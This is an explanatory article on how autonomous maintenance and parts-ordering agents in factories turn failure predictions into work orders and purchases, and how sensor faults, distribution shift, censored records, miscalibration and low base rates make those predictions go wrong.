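# Autonomous maintenance and ordering agents in manufacturing: how prediction errors become physical failures

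## What maintenance and ordering agents do

Predictive maintenance means servicing a machine when data suggest that it will soon fail. It is an alternative to two older approaches. In reactive maintenance, a plant runs a machine until it breaks, then repairs it. This uses each part's full working life, but the breakdown can come in the middle of a shift with no spare in stock. In scheduled maintenance, technicians replace parts at fixed intervals, say every 4,000 running hours, which discards many good parts and still misses those that wear out early. Predictive maintenance aims to replace a part late enough to use most of its life but before it fails, and how well it does this depends on the prediction.

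In NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026), Bill Good, vice president of manufacturing at GE Appliances, said that halting one assembly line costs $300 to $500 a minute. The company's software flags motors that run hot, a sign that they may soon fail, so that the plant can schedule repairs.

Some companies are now removing the person who decides whether to act on a prediction. A maintenance agent is software that uses predictions to create, schedule or change maintenance jobs, and an ordering agent is software that reserves parts or places orders with suppliers. Some agents use language models, while others follow fixed rules written by an engineer. In the early stages of an error, this difference matters less than what the agent is allowed to do without approval. A wrong prediction on a dashboard wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, but an agent that acts on it can send a technician to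 open a healthy machine or fill a shelf with parts that nobody needs.

### From a vibration reading to a repair

If a ball bearing in the motor of a large fan has a small pit in its outer ring, each ball that rolls over the pit gives the housing a knock. In an ordinary radial bearing, the number of knocks per second is half the number of balls, times the shaft's turns per second, times one minus the ratio of the ball's diameter to the diameter of the circle on which the balls run. With nine balls, 25 turns a second and a ratio of 0.2, that is 4.5 × 25 × 0.8, or 90 knocks a second. An accelerometer, a sensor that measures vibration, picks up the knocks through the housing and outputs a stream of numbers.

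The readings go to a data historian, a database that stores each plant reading with its arrival time. The historian also holds the motor's temperature, speed and load, which help explain the vibration because a fan also shakes more when it works harder. Novelis, a large aluminium company, has connected this stage to all the later ones, up to the repair job, as its head of data science, Chirag Agrawal, describes in Automation World's *The Insight-to-Action Gap* (2026). His software draws continuous readings from the historian of a cold mill, a plant that rolls metal without heating it. He deliberately limited the intake layer to delivering readings, and all interpretation happens later, in software whose versions his team can control.

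A model then checks the readings for anomalies. Some plants run it on a small computer next to the machine so that it keeps working when the network is down. IEEE Computer Society's *IoT, Edge, and Digital Twins* lists the usual methods, including isolation forests and autoencoders. An isolation forest scores a reading by how few random cuts through the data separate it from the rest. An autoencoder learns to reproduce normal readings and reproduces abnormal ones poorly. Both methods measure only how unusual a reading is, so someone has to use failure records or a rule of thumb to estimate the chance that the bearing will fail in the next fourteen days.

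Suppose a model puts a machine's chance of failure within fourteen days at 70%. How far to trust that number depends on the model's calibration (whether about seven in ten machines given that estimate do fail in that time) and on how rare failures are among all the monitored machines. If 70% exceeds the plant's threshold, the software issues an alert.

The alert goes to the computerized maintenance management system (CMMS), which stores each machine's history and work orders. A work order specifies the job, the machine, the time and the parts needed. In the older routine that IBM describes, people approve a work order, rank it against other jobs, schedule it and dispatch someone, on paper or by e-mail. At Novelis, a high-severity alert creates the work order automatically. The monitoring software writes a message with the machine's identifier, the alert's type and severity, the sensor values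 and the logic that triggered the alert. Servers between the plant's control network and its office network translate the message into a command to the company's SAP maintenance system, so the two networks never connect directly. The work order then enters a queue based on the type of machine and the alert level.

Agrawal sees the main gain as the removal of manual triage, in which a reliability engineer had to see the alert, interpret it, decide to act and type the work order. He regards this step as the greatest source of delay in traditional monitoring. Veerappan (2026), in *From Sensor Alert To Work Order*, also places the value in linking alerts to work orders, since many manufacturers already collect the data. Removing triage can reduce delay, but it also removes the engineer's chance to reject an alert, for example because a contractor had been hammering on the next machine all morning.

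The next step is to check for parts in the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which holds the company's stock, purchasing and accounting records. If the bearing is in stock, the system reserves it for the job. If not, a person or an ordering agent sends the supplier a purchase order with a part number, quantity, price and date. Automatic ordering is old. IBM's *What is CMMS for manufacturing?* explains that a plant can program its maintenance system to reorder a part when stock runs low. Anyone can check the stock count behind such an order by walking to the storeroom, but nothing there can confirm or refute the 70% prediction, because it concerns a failure that has not happened.

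The supplier replies with a confirmation, which may change the price or the delivery date. Then a technician locks off the fan's power, opens the housing, replaces the bearing and records what she found. At Novelis, a work order that uncovers a real fault counts as a confirmed alert, and the team retrains the model on it. A pitted ring confirms the damage but not the fourteen-day prediction. The record also has to arrive promptly. SAPinsider urges companies to measure how long their work orders and condition reports take to reach the central system, because an algorithm that analyses week-old data is too late to prevent a current failure. A late record can also lead an agent to order a second bearing for a fan that already has a new one.

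The probability of failure is lost when a prediction becomes a work order or a purchase order. Novelis attaches the sensor values and trigger logic to the work order, so a technician can at least form her own view before starting work. A purchase order normally has no field for uncertainty, so the supplier can't tell whether a bearing is for a machine that has failed or one that may fail.

### Four degrees of authority

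The harm a wrong alert can cause depends on how much the software is allowed to do in response. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

| Degree of authority | What the software does with the bearing alert | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows the alert to an engineer | No work order, no repair |
| Proposes | Drafts the work order and the parts list for approval | The draft waits, and the fan keeps running |
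| Acts unless stopped | Schedules the job and gives a planner, say, four hours to cancel it | The job goes ahead |
| Acts alone | Schedules the job and orders the parts | The job goes ahead, and nobody had a chance to object |

GE Appliances' hot motor is an example of an agent that informs. *AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance at an Industrial Pump Manufacturer*, the software firm GroupBWT's account of work for an unnamed client, describes an agent that proposes. After an anomaly alert, this agent searches SAP for spare parts and for jobs already open on the machine. It also retrieves the instructions for servicing the machine and looks up the maintenance team's roster, then prepares a draft work order with the likely fault. A second agent handles the production schedule. Each agent can access only the systems it needs for its part of the job.

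The last column of the table shows how an agent that proposes work differs from one that acts unless stopped. On a busy night, when nobody reads the messages, the proposing agent leaves every machine running, including the one that is about to fail. The agent that acts unless stopped sends technicians to every machine with an alert, including the healthy ones. Unread messages do harm in both cases, and which harm is greater depends on how often the alerts are right.

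A system's authority can also vary from step to step. Novelis's software acts alone when it creates a work order, but that only adds an entry to a database, and Agrawal does not describe who reviews the order before a technician starts. If a planner checks the queue each morning, the software acts alone on the record but acts unless stopped on the machine. At GE Appliances, the software only informs staff about motors, but NPR found that cameras at the company's plant in LaFayette, Georgia, stop a section of the line without waiting for anyone when they detect a fault such as the wrong gasket on an oven. The system then plays music until someone comes. A false stop lasts a few minutes, each costing several hundred dollars, and a worker can restart the line.

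Some steps are harder to undo than others. A purchase order mostly commits money until the goods arrive. If a planner discovers on Wednesday that Monday's alert was false, the buyer can try to cancel. The supplier may charge a fee, or refuse because it has already machined a special part, and then the plant owns a bearing earlier than it needed one. Once a technician has uncoupled the motor and pulled the bearing off its shaft, however, cancelling the work order doesn't undo the work. The pulling force can dent the running surfaces, so even a healthy bearing may end up as scrap, and reassembling the fan can introduce misalignment and dirt.

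When an agent misses a needed repair or order, there is no action to cancel. If a failing bearing is not repaired in time, it seizes and may ruin the shaft too, and the cheap repair that was possible a week earlier is no longer an option. If the lead time for a late order (the time between placing it and receiving the goods) is six weeks, a rush fee may shorten the wait but will seldom remove it.

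So it makes little sense to give an agent the same authority at every step. A plant might reasonably let software buy a cheap standard bearing without approval but still require a signature before anyone opens the fan. Practitioners give broadly similar advice. *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems* (Maldeniya, 2026) recommends starting with draft work orders and extending the automation only after a plant has validated its controls. It also recommends judging whether a repair is technically right separately from whether the plant can carry it out now. Norbert Jung, who heads Bosch Connected Industry, argued in Fortune (2025) that agents should present options, show their logic and defer to operators when their confidence is low. This last safeguard does not help when an agent is confident but wrong.

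### How far deployment has gone

The largest reported number of agents comes from GE Appliances (2026), which announced in April 2026 that it had deployed more than 800 AI agents across manufacturing, logistics and supply chain on a Google Cloud platform. The company describes using them to summarize shifts, answer employees' questions about production data, show line yields and equipment health live, and search customer feedback for defects. All of these uses provide information. The company doesn't mention any agents that create work orders or buy parts. It may have some, but the figure of 800 is not evidence of autonomous maintenance.

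In the same announcement, GE Appliances claims a 25% reduction in backorders, which are orders that a company has accepted but cannot yet fill. Google Cloud (2026) published the same wording. PYMNTS, a trade outlet, reported that a single agent "cut back orders 25%", which could be misread as a 25% cut in purchasing. GE Appliances credits an agent, introduced in 2025, that automates enquiries about order status with more than 600 suppliers. The announcement does not describe it as placing orders. The backordered parts appear to be service parts for appliances that customers already own (about 27 million parts and accessories a year), not spares for the factory's own machines.

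The system at Novelis is the clearest named case of software that creates work orders without approval, although Agrawal does not say which mill it runs in. He reports 84% less unplanned downtime, $5.3 million in avoided costs and alert accuracy above 80%. He designed the system he is assessing, gives no period for the comparison and does not define accuracy. If he means the share of alerts that were correct, then up to one alert in five was wrong. That error rate may be acceptable when the alternative is a stopped mill, but judging it would require knowing what technicians did to the healthy machines that were flagged. To limit the maintenance team's workload, the system responds to low-severity alerts with only a dashboard notice and perhaps an e-mail. Agrawal warns in Automation World that a work order for every threshold alarm would overwhelm the team and destroy its trust in the alerts.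 He adds that Konverge AI, which built the software, has repeated the design for other manufacturers, which he does not name.

In the documented cases, ordering agents start work after a person or an older system has placed the order. Lemvigh-Müller, a Danish wholesaler of steel, plumbing and electrical goods, sends about 175,000 purchase orders a year, and suppliers return about 60% of their confirmations as unstructured documents such as PDF files. According to SAP's *AI Agents to Take Over 100,000 Manual Order Confirmations at Lemvigh‑Müller* (2026), several agents now read these files, compare them with the original orders, identify changes in price, quantity or date, and update the company's data almost at once. The project took ten weeks from first tests to production. These agents update records autonomously, but they process replies to orders, and the company is a wholesaler rather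 than a manufacturer.

SourceDay (2026), which sells purchasing software to manufacturers and distributors, published the most detailed count of automated order changes. Its system identified 597,000 supplier-proposed changes to existing orders as eligible for automatic handling and carried out 52,000 of them, about 9%, without manual intervention, using tolerances that its customers set. SourceDay presents the ratio as proof that its controls work, but it also means that customers did not automate most of the changes the vendor considered suitable.

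The most common recommendations include accepting price decreases, small price increases and delays of less than seven days. A six-day delay is minor for most goods, but it would move the fan bearing's delivery from day ten to day sixteen, two days after the model's fourteen-day window ends. SourceDay's categories don't account for why the plant needs the part, so a buyer would have to set tighter tolerances for urgent repairs.

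Large manufacturers are adopting purchasing agents more cautiously than the word "agent" suggests. BMW had introduced ten agents for supplier quality, purchasing workflows and data analysis by mid-2025, according to SupplyChain360's *BMW Installs AI Nerve Center in Procurement Operations*. The applications that the article describes in detail help staff compare bids and build tenders. BMW planned to have later versions flag performance problems without human involvement.

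Vendors claim much more. Augury, which monitors machines, and MaintainX, which sells maintenance management software, connected their products so that an anomaly automatically creates a work order. Automation World's *Augury and MaintainX Integrate Technologies for Maintenance Workflows* (2026) repeats Augury's claim that this can bring unexpected downtime to zero. GEP (2026), which sells purchasing software, writes that agents check requests for maintenance supplies against contracts and catalogues and place the orders autonomously. Manufacturing Digital's *Smart Manufacturing and AI-Driven Procurement Integrations* cites a case from the consultancy McKinsey in which an aircraft manufacturer used agents to automate order execution and inventory management, cut active inventory by 30% and raised operating profit by about $700 million. Outsiders can't check the case because the manufacturer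 isn't named, and "order execution" might mean purchases from suppliers or jobs on the shop floor. After SAP announced agent features in 2026, SAPinsider advised SAP's customers to plan toward the full sequence, in which a vibration anomaly leads to an automatically ordered part and a scheduled repair.

These accounts include no named factory where software places new orders for spare parts based on a failure prediction without approval. All the figures come from companies that built, sold or bought the software, and such companies rarely announce projects they abandoned. None comes from an independent count of plants. The figures show that software creates work orders and changes supplier orders without review in at least a few businesses, but not how many factories allow it.

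## How failure predictions go wrong

The prediction for the fan bearing starts with an accelerometer screwed, glued or clamped to the housing, and this sensor can fail long before the bearing does. If the mount works loose, the sensor's own rattling can look like a bearing fault, and its weaker pickup of the bearing's high-frequency vibration can hide a real one. A drifting sensor's output changes slowly although the machine stays the same, so a temperature probe that gains one degree a month will make a sound motor look hot within a year. A dead sensor may output a steady zero, which looks like a fan running perfectly smoothly.

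Software can distinguish a missing sensor reading from a true zero. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass, 2026) describes a model that does this with a flag on every reading that marks whether a valid measurement exists. The evaluation used 27 simulated refrigerators, so it doesn't show how often sensors fail in practice.

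There is better evidence from wind turbines. In *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Measurement Data Quality Assessment and Erroneous Signal Identification*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 57,643 vibration records from 14 turbines on 12 wind farms, covering 2019 to 2025. Some records were useless because a sensor had malfunctioned or the turbine had stopped. Valid records concentrate their energy at frequencies tied to the rotating parts, while many invalid ones spread it almost evenly across frequencies. The team, which works for the turbine maker Mingyang, measured this spread and used it to train three standard classifiers. Each classified more than 99% of the test records correctly.

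That figure comes from a random split, so the test records came from the same 14 turbines as the training records. A follow-up, *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), added 4,152 records from three other wind farms and reports that the method worked on them without retraining. It is unclear how common bad records are. By the first paper's definitions, 10,821 of its 14,332 test records (76%) were invalid, which is hard to believe of working turbines. The two classes may be swapped in the paper's table, in which case the share is 24%. Either way, the records may not be a representative sample.

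Such a filter can also cause a missed failure. A badly damaged bearing produces broad noise instead of distinct knocks, so a filter that discards noisy records might discard the most urgent one. Yuan and colleagues did not diagnose faults, so their accuracy figure doesn't measure how often this happens. An agent could reasonably treat a rejected record as a reason to have someone check the sensor, but not as evidence that the machine is healthy.

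### Changed machines and rare failures

Even with a perfect sensor, a model can fail if the machine no longer runs as it did when the model was trained, a change statisticians call a distribution shift. If the plant slows the fan from 25 turns a second to 20, the pitted bearing's knocks drop from 90 a second to 72, and a model that watches the band around 90 will miss the damage. Changes in load or product can also cause errors. A mill that switches to a harder alloy draws more current and vibrates more, so a model that has seen only the softer alloy may flag a healthy motor.

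A model can fail even on another bearing of the same type. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) tested published methods on machines that were not in the training data. On a set of bearing recordings from Paderborn, they held out one whole bearing for each type of damage. Methods with published accuracies of 99.7–99.9% reached 58–67%, and every one of them mistook inner-ring damage on the held-out bearing for outer-ring damage. The team wrote its own versions of the methods and could not obtain the original data splits, so some of the gap may come from the reconstruction. The mistake suggests that the models had partly memorised individual bearings, though it would be harmless for the fan, since a technician replaces the whole bearing either way.

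The shortage of failures also makes prediction models hard to evaluate. *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso et al., 2022) describes sensor data from a train's air compressor with only three recorded failures, two air leaks and one oil leak. A model that catches only 37% of failures in the long run would still predict all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect record on three failures is weak evidence that a model is reliable.

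Benamirouche and colleagues note that rare failures can make a model's estimates unstable, and that researchers often respond by giving failures extra weight in training. This helps a model detect failures but inflates the probabilities. If 2% of machines fail and engineers weight each failure 49 times, failures and non-failures count equally, and a machine with an ordinary 2% risk gets an estimate of 50%. Someone has to convert the output back before a plant compares it with a threshold. An agent that receives only the number can't tell whether it has been converted.

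### Repairs that hide failures

When a technician replaces a bearing on day 200, the record shows that the bearing lasted at least 200 days, but not when it would have failed. Statisticians call such a record censored. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) uses three machines to illustrate the problem. The first runs until it fails, so every earlier reading has a known time to failure. The second is repaired halfway through and fails later. Its early readings are misleading because the repair changed how long it lasted. The third never fails during the study, so simple methods for predicting remaining life can't use its data.

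According to *SurvCF(t)* (2026), most maintenance datasets are heavily censored, with few machines that ran to failure. An engineer who counts every replacement as a failure will underestimate how long parts last. Dropping the replaced parts also leads to underestimates, because it removes many of the long-lived ones.

Survival analysis, a branch of statistics designed for such data, does better. It records the bearing as "lasted at least 200 days" and combines this with data from the bearings that did fail. The basic form works when the bearing was replaced for a reason unrelated to its condition, such as a summer shutdown of the whole line.

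A maintenance agent breaks that assumption by design, because it replaces the bearings that look most likely to fail. If it acts on every prediction above 70%, the plant sees almost no outcomes for those bearings and can't check whether seven in ten of them would have failed. The replaced bearings still need labels for the next training run. If they are labeled "no failure", the new model will rate the same vibration as harmless, and if they are labeled "failure", it will repeat the old model's alerts, including the false ones. Inspecting the old part, as at Novelis, can confirm damage but can't show when the part would have failed.

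*Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) treats this as a problem of cause and effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same machine under another schedule. Its method estimates the missing outcome from similar machines that received different maintenance. Human planners vary maintenance unintentionally when they postpone jobs, ignore alerts they distrust or run out of technicians. An agent that always applies the same rule removes this variation, and with it the evidence that could show the rule is wrong. A plant could restore some of the variation by skipping repairs after a few randomly chosen alerts, on machines where a breakdown is cheap and harmless, and monitoring those machines closely.

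### Checking a stated probability

Calibration can be measured when outcomes are known. The table groups invented predictions for 200 machines and shows how many machines in each group failed within the stated time.

| Stated probability | Machines | Failures | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 20% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 50% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 80% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. As *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains, points below the diagonal mean the model overstates the risk. All four points in this example lie below it, at (5, 2), (20, 10), (50, 30) and (80, 50). With a threshold of 70%, the plant would send technicians to the ten machines in the last row, five of which didn't need a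 repair in that period.

*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that the diagram can mislead when some groups contain few cases. This matters for rare failures. Five failures among ten machines are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The group that triggers repairs usually has the fewest machines, so the plant has the least evidence about the predictions it acts on.

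The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 if the machine failed and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In the 80% row, each of the five failures contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the five survivors contributes 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 3.4. The other rows add 2.05, 6.0 and 7.5, bringing the sum to 18.95. Dividing by 200 machines gives a Brier score of 0.095.

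Of the 200 machines, 22 failed, a base rate of 11%. Assigning every machine an 11% chance of failure would score 0.098, so the model's score of 0.095 is barely better than using the base rate alone.

The reason becomes visible when the score is split into three parts, with a formula that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

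Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by group size, and is 0.014 here. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies lie from the overall 11%, and is 0.017. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.098. So the model separates risky machines from safe ones, but its inflated probabilities cancel about four-fifths of the benefit.

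Isotonic regression can repair that kind of error fairly easily. It replaces each stated probability with an observed frequency, while never giving a higher original score a lower corrected one. In the example, 80% becomes 50% and 50% becomes 30%, and the Brier score on these machines falls to 0.081. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that the method yields calibrated probabilities as the amount of data grows, provided that the original model was not trained on those data. A plant with an active maintenance agent lacks such fresh outcomes for machines with high predicted probabilities of failure.

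### Intervals for remaining life

Many models estimate a part's remaining useful life instead of its probability of failure. A single estimate, such as 30 days, is a poor basis for choosing a repair date or ordering a bearing with a six-week lead time. An interval such as 18 to 42 days, with 90% confidence, is more useful if the 90% is accurate. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard-drive failures, defines intervals as calibrated if they contain the outcome at the stated rate. If 95% intervals contain only half of the outcomes, they are too narrow.

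Conformal prediction is a popular way to build such intervals because it works with any model, even a bad one. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, goes as follows:

1. Train the model on some of the bearings and set the others aside, say 99 that ran until they failed.
2. Predict the remaining life of each of the 99 and note the size of the error in days.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 12 days.
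4. For a new bearing, add and subtract 12 days from the prediction. A prediction of 30 days becomes 18 to 42.

If the new bearing comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the interval contains the bearing's true life. This reasoning assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, only that the bearings are exchangeable, which means that shuffling the 99 old bearings and the new one would make no statistical difference.

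Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all bearings. If 80% of the bearings are new and their intervals contain the true value 98% of the time, the intervals for the worn 20% could contain it only 58% of the time and the average would still be 90%. The method also requires records of complete lifetimes, at least nine for a 90% interval, so a plant with three recorded failures, like the owner of the train compressor, gets an interval of infinite width.

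Drift breaks exchangeability. If the mill starts rolling harder metal, bearings wear faster and the model's errors grow, but the margin stays at 12 days because it was calculated from earlier errors. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls such violations "all too common" and warns that the resulting predictions can mislead.

The loss of coverage can be large. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports tests of a model that predicted the strength of steel, not machine life, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 91.0% of the time in the best test, but only 37.6% of the time when the data came from a source the model had never seen. The average width of the intervals ranged only from 357 to 412 megapascals across the tests, so a user could not have told from the width that most of the intervals for the new source were wrong. *Decomposition-Based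 Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025), which studies chains in which one model feeds another, found a smaller loss. A conventional conformal method with a 90% target reached 73% coverage under a gradual shift in the first stage and 69% under a rapid one. The paper's own method reached 84% and 80%, but its intervals were wider and it sometimes gave no interval at all. A missing interval can be useful to a maintenance agent as a clear signal to ask a person.

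If only the inputs have changed, for example because the fan now runs at low speed more often, engineers can compensate by giving more weight to the old low-speed errors. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that this restores the guarantee if the link between inputs and lifetime stays the same and the engineers know how much more common each operating condition has become. In practice they have to estimate that ratio. If a new lubricant makes bearings fail sooner at every speed, the link has changed, and reweighting old errors won't help. *SteelAgent* suggests tracking how often recent prediction intervals contained the true value, but that requires measured outcomes, and remaining life can be measured only once a part fails.

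### Simulated engines and real plants

Much of the research on remaining life relies on C-MAPSS, a set of simulated jet-engine data from NASA. Each training engine starts in working order and develops a fault that grows until the engine fails. A model takes a test engine's sensor readings up to some point and predicts how many cycles, roughly flights, remain.

NASA's scoring rule penalizes late predictions more than early ones, because a late prediction may leave an engine in service after it should have come in for maintenance. Let d be the predicted remaining life minus the true remaining life, in cycles. If d is negative, the prediction was too early, and the engine adds e^(−d/13) − 1 to the score. If d is zero or positive, it adds e^(d/10) − 1. The score is the sum over all engines, and lower is better. A prediction that is 20 cycles too early adds 3.7 points, and one that is 20 cycles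 too late adds 6.4.

The penalty also grows exponentially. One prediction that is 50 cycles late adds a penalty of 147 points, about the same as 86 predictions that are each 10 cycles late. A single engine with a bad prediction can therefore dominate a model's score. The rule suits an aircraft, where a failure in flight could be catastrophic. For a fan with a spare beside it, early and late predictions might deserve nearly equal penalties, depending on costs and thresholds.

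Good results on this benchmark depend partly on capping the true remaining life of the test engines at 125 cycles, which many papers do because a nearly new engine shows few signs of wear. Chen and colleagues rebuilt four published methods and, with the cap, came close to the published errors for three of them, at 13.7 to 18.7 cycles. When they trained and scored all four on the true remaining life, the errors on the same engines rose to between 31 and 37 cycles. Nearly new engines don't explain all of the increase, because the errors were still 25 to 34 cycles for engines within 125 cycles of failure, whose true remaining life is unaffected by the cap. A planner doesn't know in advance which engines are in that range, so the uncapped figures are closer to what she would face.

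C-MAPSS also differs from a plant in ways that no scoring convention can fix. Its simulated engines fail from a small set of programmed faults, their sensors stay attached, and nobody repairs a training engine before it fails. In a plant, a forklift can hit the fan, or a technician can use the wrong grease. Sensors also come loose, and technicians replace bearings before they fail, so the records don't show how long those bearings would have lasted. Loose sensors and these incomplete, or censored, records are among the main reasons predictions fail in the field.

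*A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses a popular dataset of 10,000 synthetic milling machine records, in which preset rules determine most failures. For example, heat failures depend on the difference between process and air temperature. A model can do well by learning these rules. The dataset also contains 19 random failures that no sensor reading could predict. The study excluded them from its prediction target, but nobody can exclude such failures in a real plant.

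Test results can be misleading even when the data come from real machines. Chen and colleagues point out that industrial datasets often hold vast numbers of readings from very few machines. With a well-known bearing dataset from Case Western Reserve University, pieces of the same recording ended up in both the training and test data, which inflated the results.

The same team also let language-model agents build predictors for 24 public datasets, then tested the predictors on machines or operating conditions the agents had not seen. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, removed 43% of a simple baseline's error on average and beat most of the published methods. Yet in about five of its 58 runs, it delivered a predictor worse than the baseline. The agents could test their work only on the machines they had, so a plant that lets an agent build its own model should hold back data from some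 machines to test it.

### Why most alerts can be false

A good model can produce mostly false alerts if failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 machines will fail within 30 days. A model that detects 90% of these failures and raises a false alert on 5% of the healthy machines will produce 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones.

| | Will fail | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
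| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts are right, or 27%. The model detects 90% of failing machines and gives false alerts for 5% of healthy ones, but there are 49 times as many healthy machines, so false alerts outnumber correct ones. In general, the share of alerts that are right is b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f), where b is the base rate, s is the share of failures detected and f is the share of healthy machines with a false alert. If 10% of the machines were due to fail, two-thirds of the same model's alerts would be right. At 0.5%, about one in twelve would be.

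Overall accuracy does not reveal this. The model classifies 949 of the 1,000 machines correctly, or 94.9%, while software that never raised an alert would get 98%. If Novelis's "alert accuracy above 80%" means that over 80% of alerts were correct, a plant with a 2% base rate and 90% detection could match it only if fewer than 0.5% of healthy machines triggered false alerts, a tenth of the rate in the example.

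The meaning of a 5% false-alert rate also depends on the period it covers, which in the example is the whole 30 days. If a model instead had a 5% chance of a false alert each day, independently of other days, 79% of healthy machines would have at least one over 30 days. If a vendor quotes the rate per reading, the system may produce far more false alerts than the buyer expects.

Benchmarks usually contain a much larger share of failures than a plant does. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports that its model flagged 24 of the 25 simulated engines that needed maintenance and raised three false alerts among the rest, so 89% of its alerts were right. But a quarter of the test engines needed maintenance. With the same detection and false-alert rates, the plant with 1,000 machines and a 2% base rate would get about 19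 true alerts and 39 false ones, so only about a third would be right.

Repairs made in response to alerts also change the training data. If technicians act on all 67 alerts and every repair succeeds, the month's records will show two failures instead of 20. Someone who reads those records without the repair history could conclude that the machines rarely fail, or that the model misses every failure.

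### What field studies report

*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 20% of the alarms from typical monitoring systems are informative. Analysts interviewed for the paper, from two large process companies in northern Sweden and an equipment supplier, wanted fewer false alarms, especially those from cable and sensor faults. The 20% figure fits the base-rate arithmetic, but the paper gives no alarm count and doesn't define "informative". An alarm about a real but minor defect, for example, might be correct but not useful to the analyst. In these plants, an analyst still reviews each alarm before anyone writes a work order.

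*From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) tested a failure predictor on an industrial case from the shipbuilder Fincantieri and on milling-machine data. The researchers varied the alert threshold from 1.5 to 10.5 on the model's own scale and counted false alerts and correct predictions. Higher thresholds reduced false alerts, but in some cases the model then predicted no failures. The researchers had four failure-free scenarios in which to count false alerts, which is enough to compare thresholds but far too few to estimate how many false alerts a fleet would produce in a year.

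*CARE to Compare* (2024) provides a public wind-turbine dataset that is more informative about false alerts. It contains 89 years of operating data from 36 turbines, with 44 periods that led up to a fault and 51 of normal running. Its scoring method rewards early detection and penalises false alarms, which many earlier studies ignored in favour of a few successful cases. But 46% of the periods precede a fault, so a much larger share of alerts will be correct on this dataset than on a working wind farm. Chen and colleagues also found that data collection or preparation had left a shortcut, a pattern that lets a model score well without detecting the fault.

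Measurements of calibration on working factory machines are harder to find. They would need stated probabilities, a long period without retraining and machines that nobody repaired in response to the prediction. Löwenmark and colleagues know of no public industrial dataset with reliable labels of how faults develop, and few plants would let machines break down to create one. A company can still record the probability behind each alert, the condition of every removed part and the date of every failure that came without warning. Without those records, it can't tell whether failures its agent predicts with 70% probability happen about seven times in ten or, as in the example with 1,000 machines, closer to one in four.

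## How a predicted probability becomes a maintenance decision

Whether a 10% risk of failure justifies a repair depends on what the failure would cost, what the repair costs and how well the repair works. An engineer can weigh these by experience, but a maintenance agent needs a rule, usually a threshold probability above which it schedules the job.

### The threshold for intervening

Let p be the probability that a machine fails in the coming period, C the cost of that failure and e the share of such failures that the job prevents. On average, the job saves p·e·C. It costs M in labour, parts and lost production. It also has a chance r of causing a failure itself, for example because a technician misaligns the shaft, and this adds an average cost of r·C. The plant should intervene when

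p·e·C > M + r·C

or, after dividing both sides by e·C, when p > (M + r·C) / (e·C).

Suppose a seized fan costs the plant $100,000. Replacing the bearing costs $4,000, prevents 90% of failures and causes a failure in 1% of cases. The expected cost of replacement is then $4,000 + $1,000 = $5,000, and the risk threshold for replacing the bearing is $5,000 / $90,000, or about 5.6%. A fan with a 7% risk should get a new bearing even though it would probably have survived without one. Even a perfectly calibrated model will therefore trigger many repairs on machines that would not have failed, so a high share of false alerts doesn't by itself show that an agent decides badly.

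The same formula gives the cost of a wrong probability. If the model estimates a fan's risk at 10% when it is really 3%, the agent schedules a $5,000 job that saves only 0.03 × $90,000 = $2,700 on average, a waste of $2,300. If the model estimates 3% and the true risk is 10%, the agent doesn't schedule the job. The plant loses $4,000 on average, because the $5,000 job would have saved $9,000. An error costs nothing here if the estimate and the true risk are on the same side of the threshold, since a fan with a 30% risk needs the job even if the model estimates 60%.

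A shared model can repeat on every fan a mistake that an engineer might make on only one. If 200 fans each have a 3% risk of failure but the model predicts 10%, the plant carries out 200 jobs and wastes 200 × $2,300 = $460,000. On average, those jobs prevent 5.4 failures and cause 2.

The plant's records may make this look like a success. The model predicted 20 failures among the 200 fans, and after the repairs the plant can expect 2.6, of which 0.6 are failures the repairs didn't prevent and 2 are failures they caused. A manager could easily conclude that the agent had prevented 17 breakdowns. If the 10% had been right, the expected number after the repairs would have been 4, which is too close to 2.6 for the manager to tell the two cases apart from one period's count.

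The threshold is also sensitive to r, and would rise to 10% if one job in twenty caused a failure. It can't fall below r/e (1.1% in the example), however expensive the failure, because the repair can cause the breakdown it is meant to prevent.

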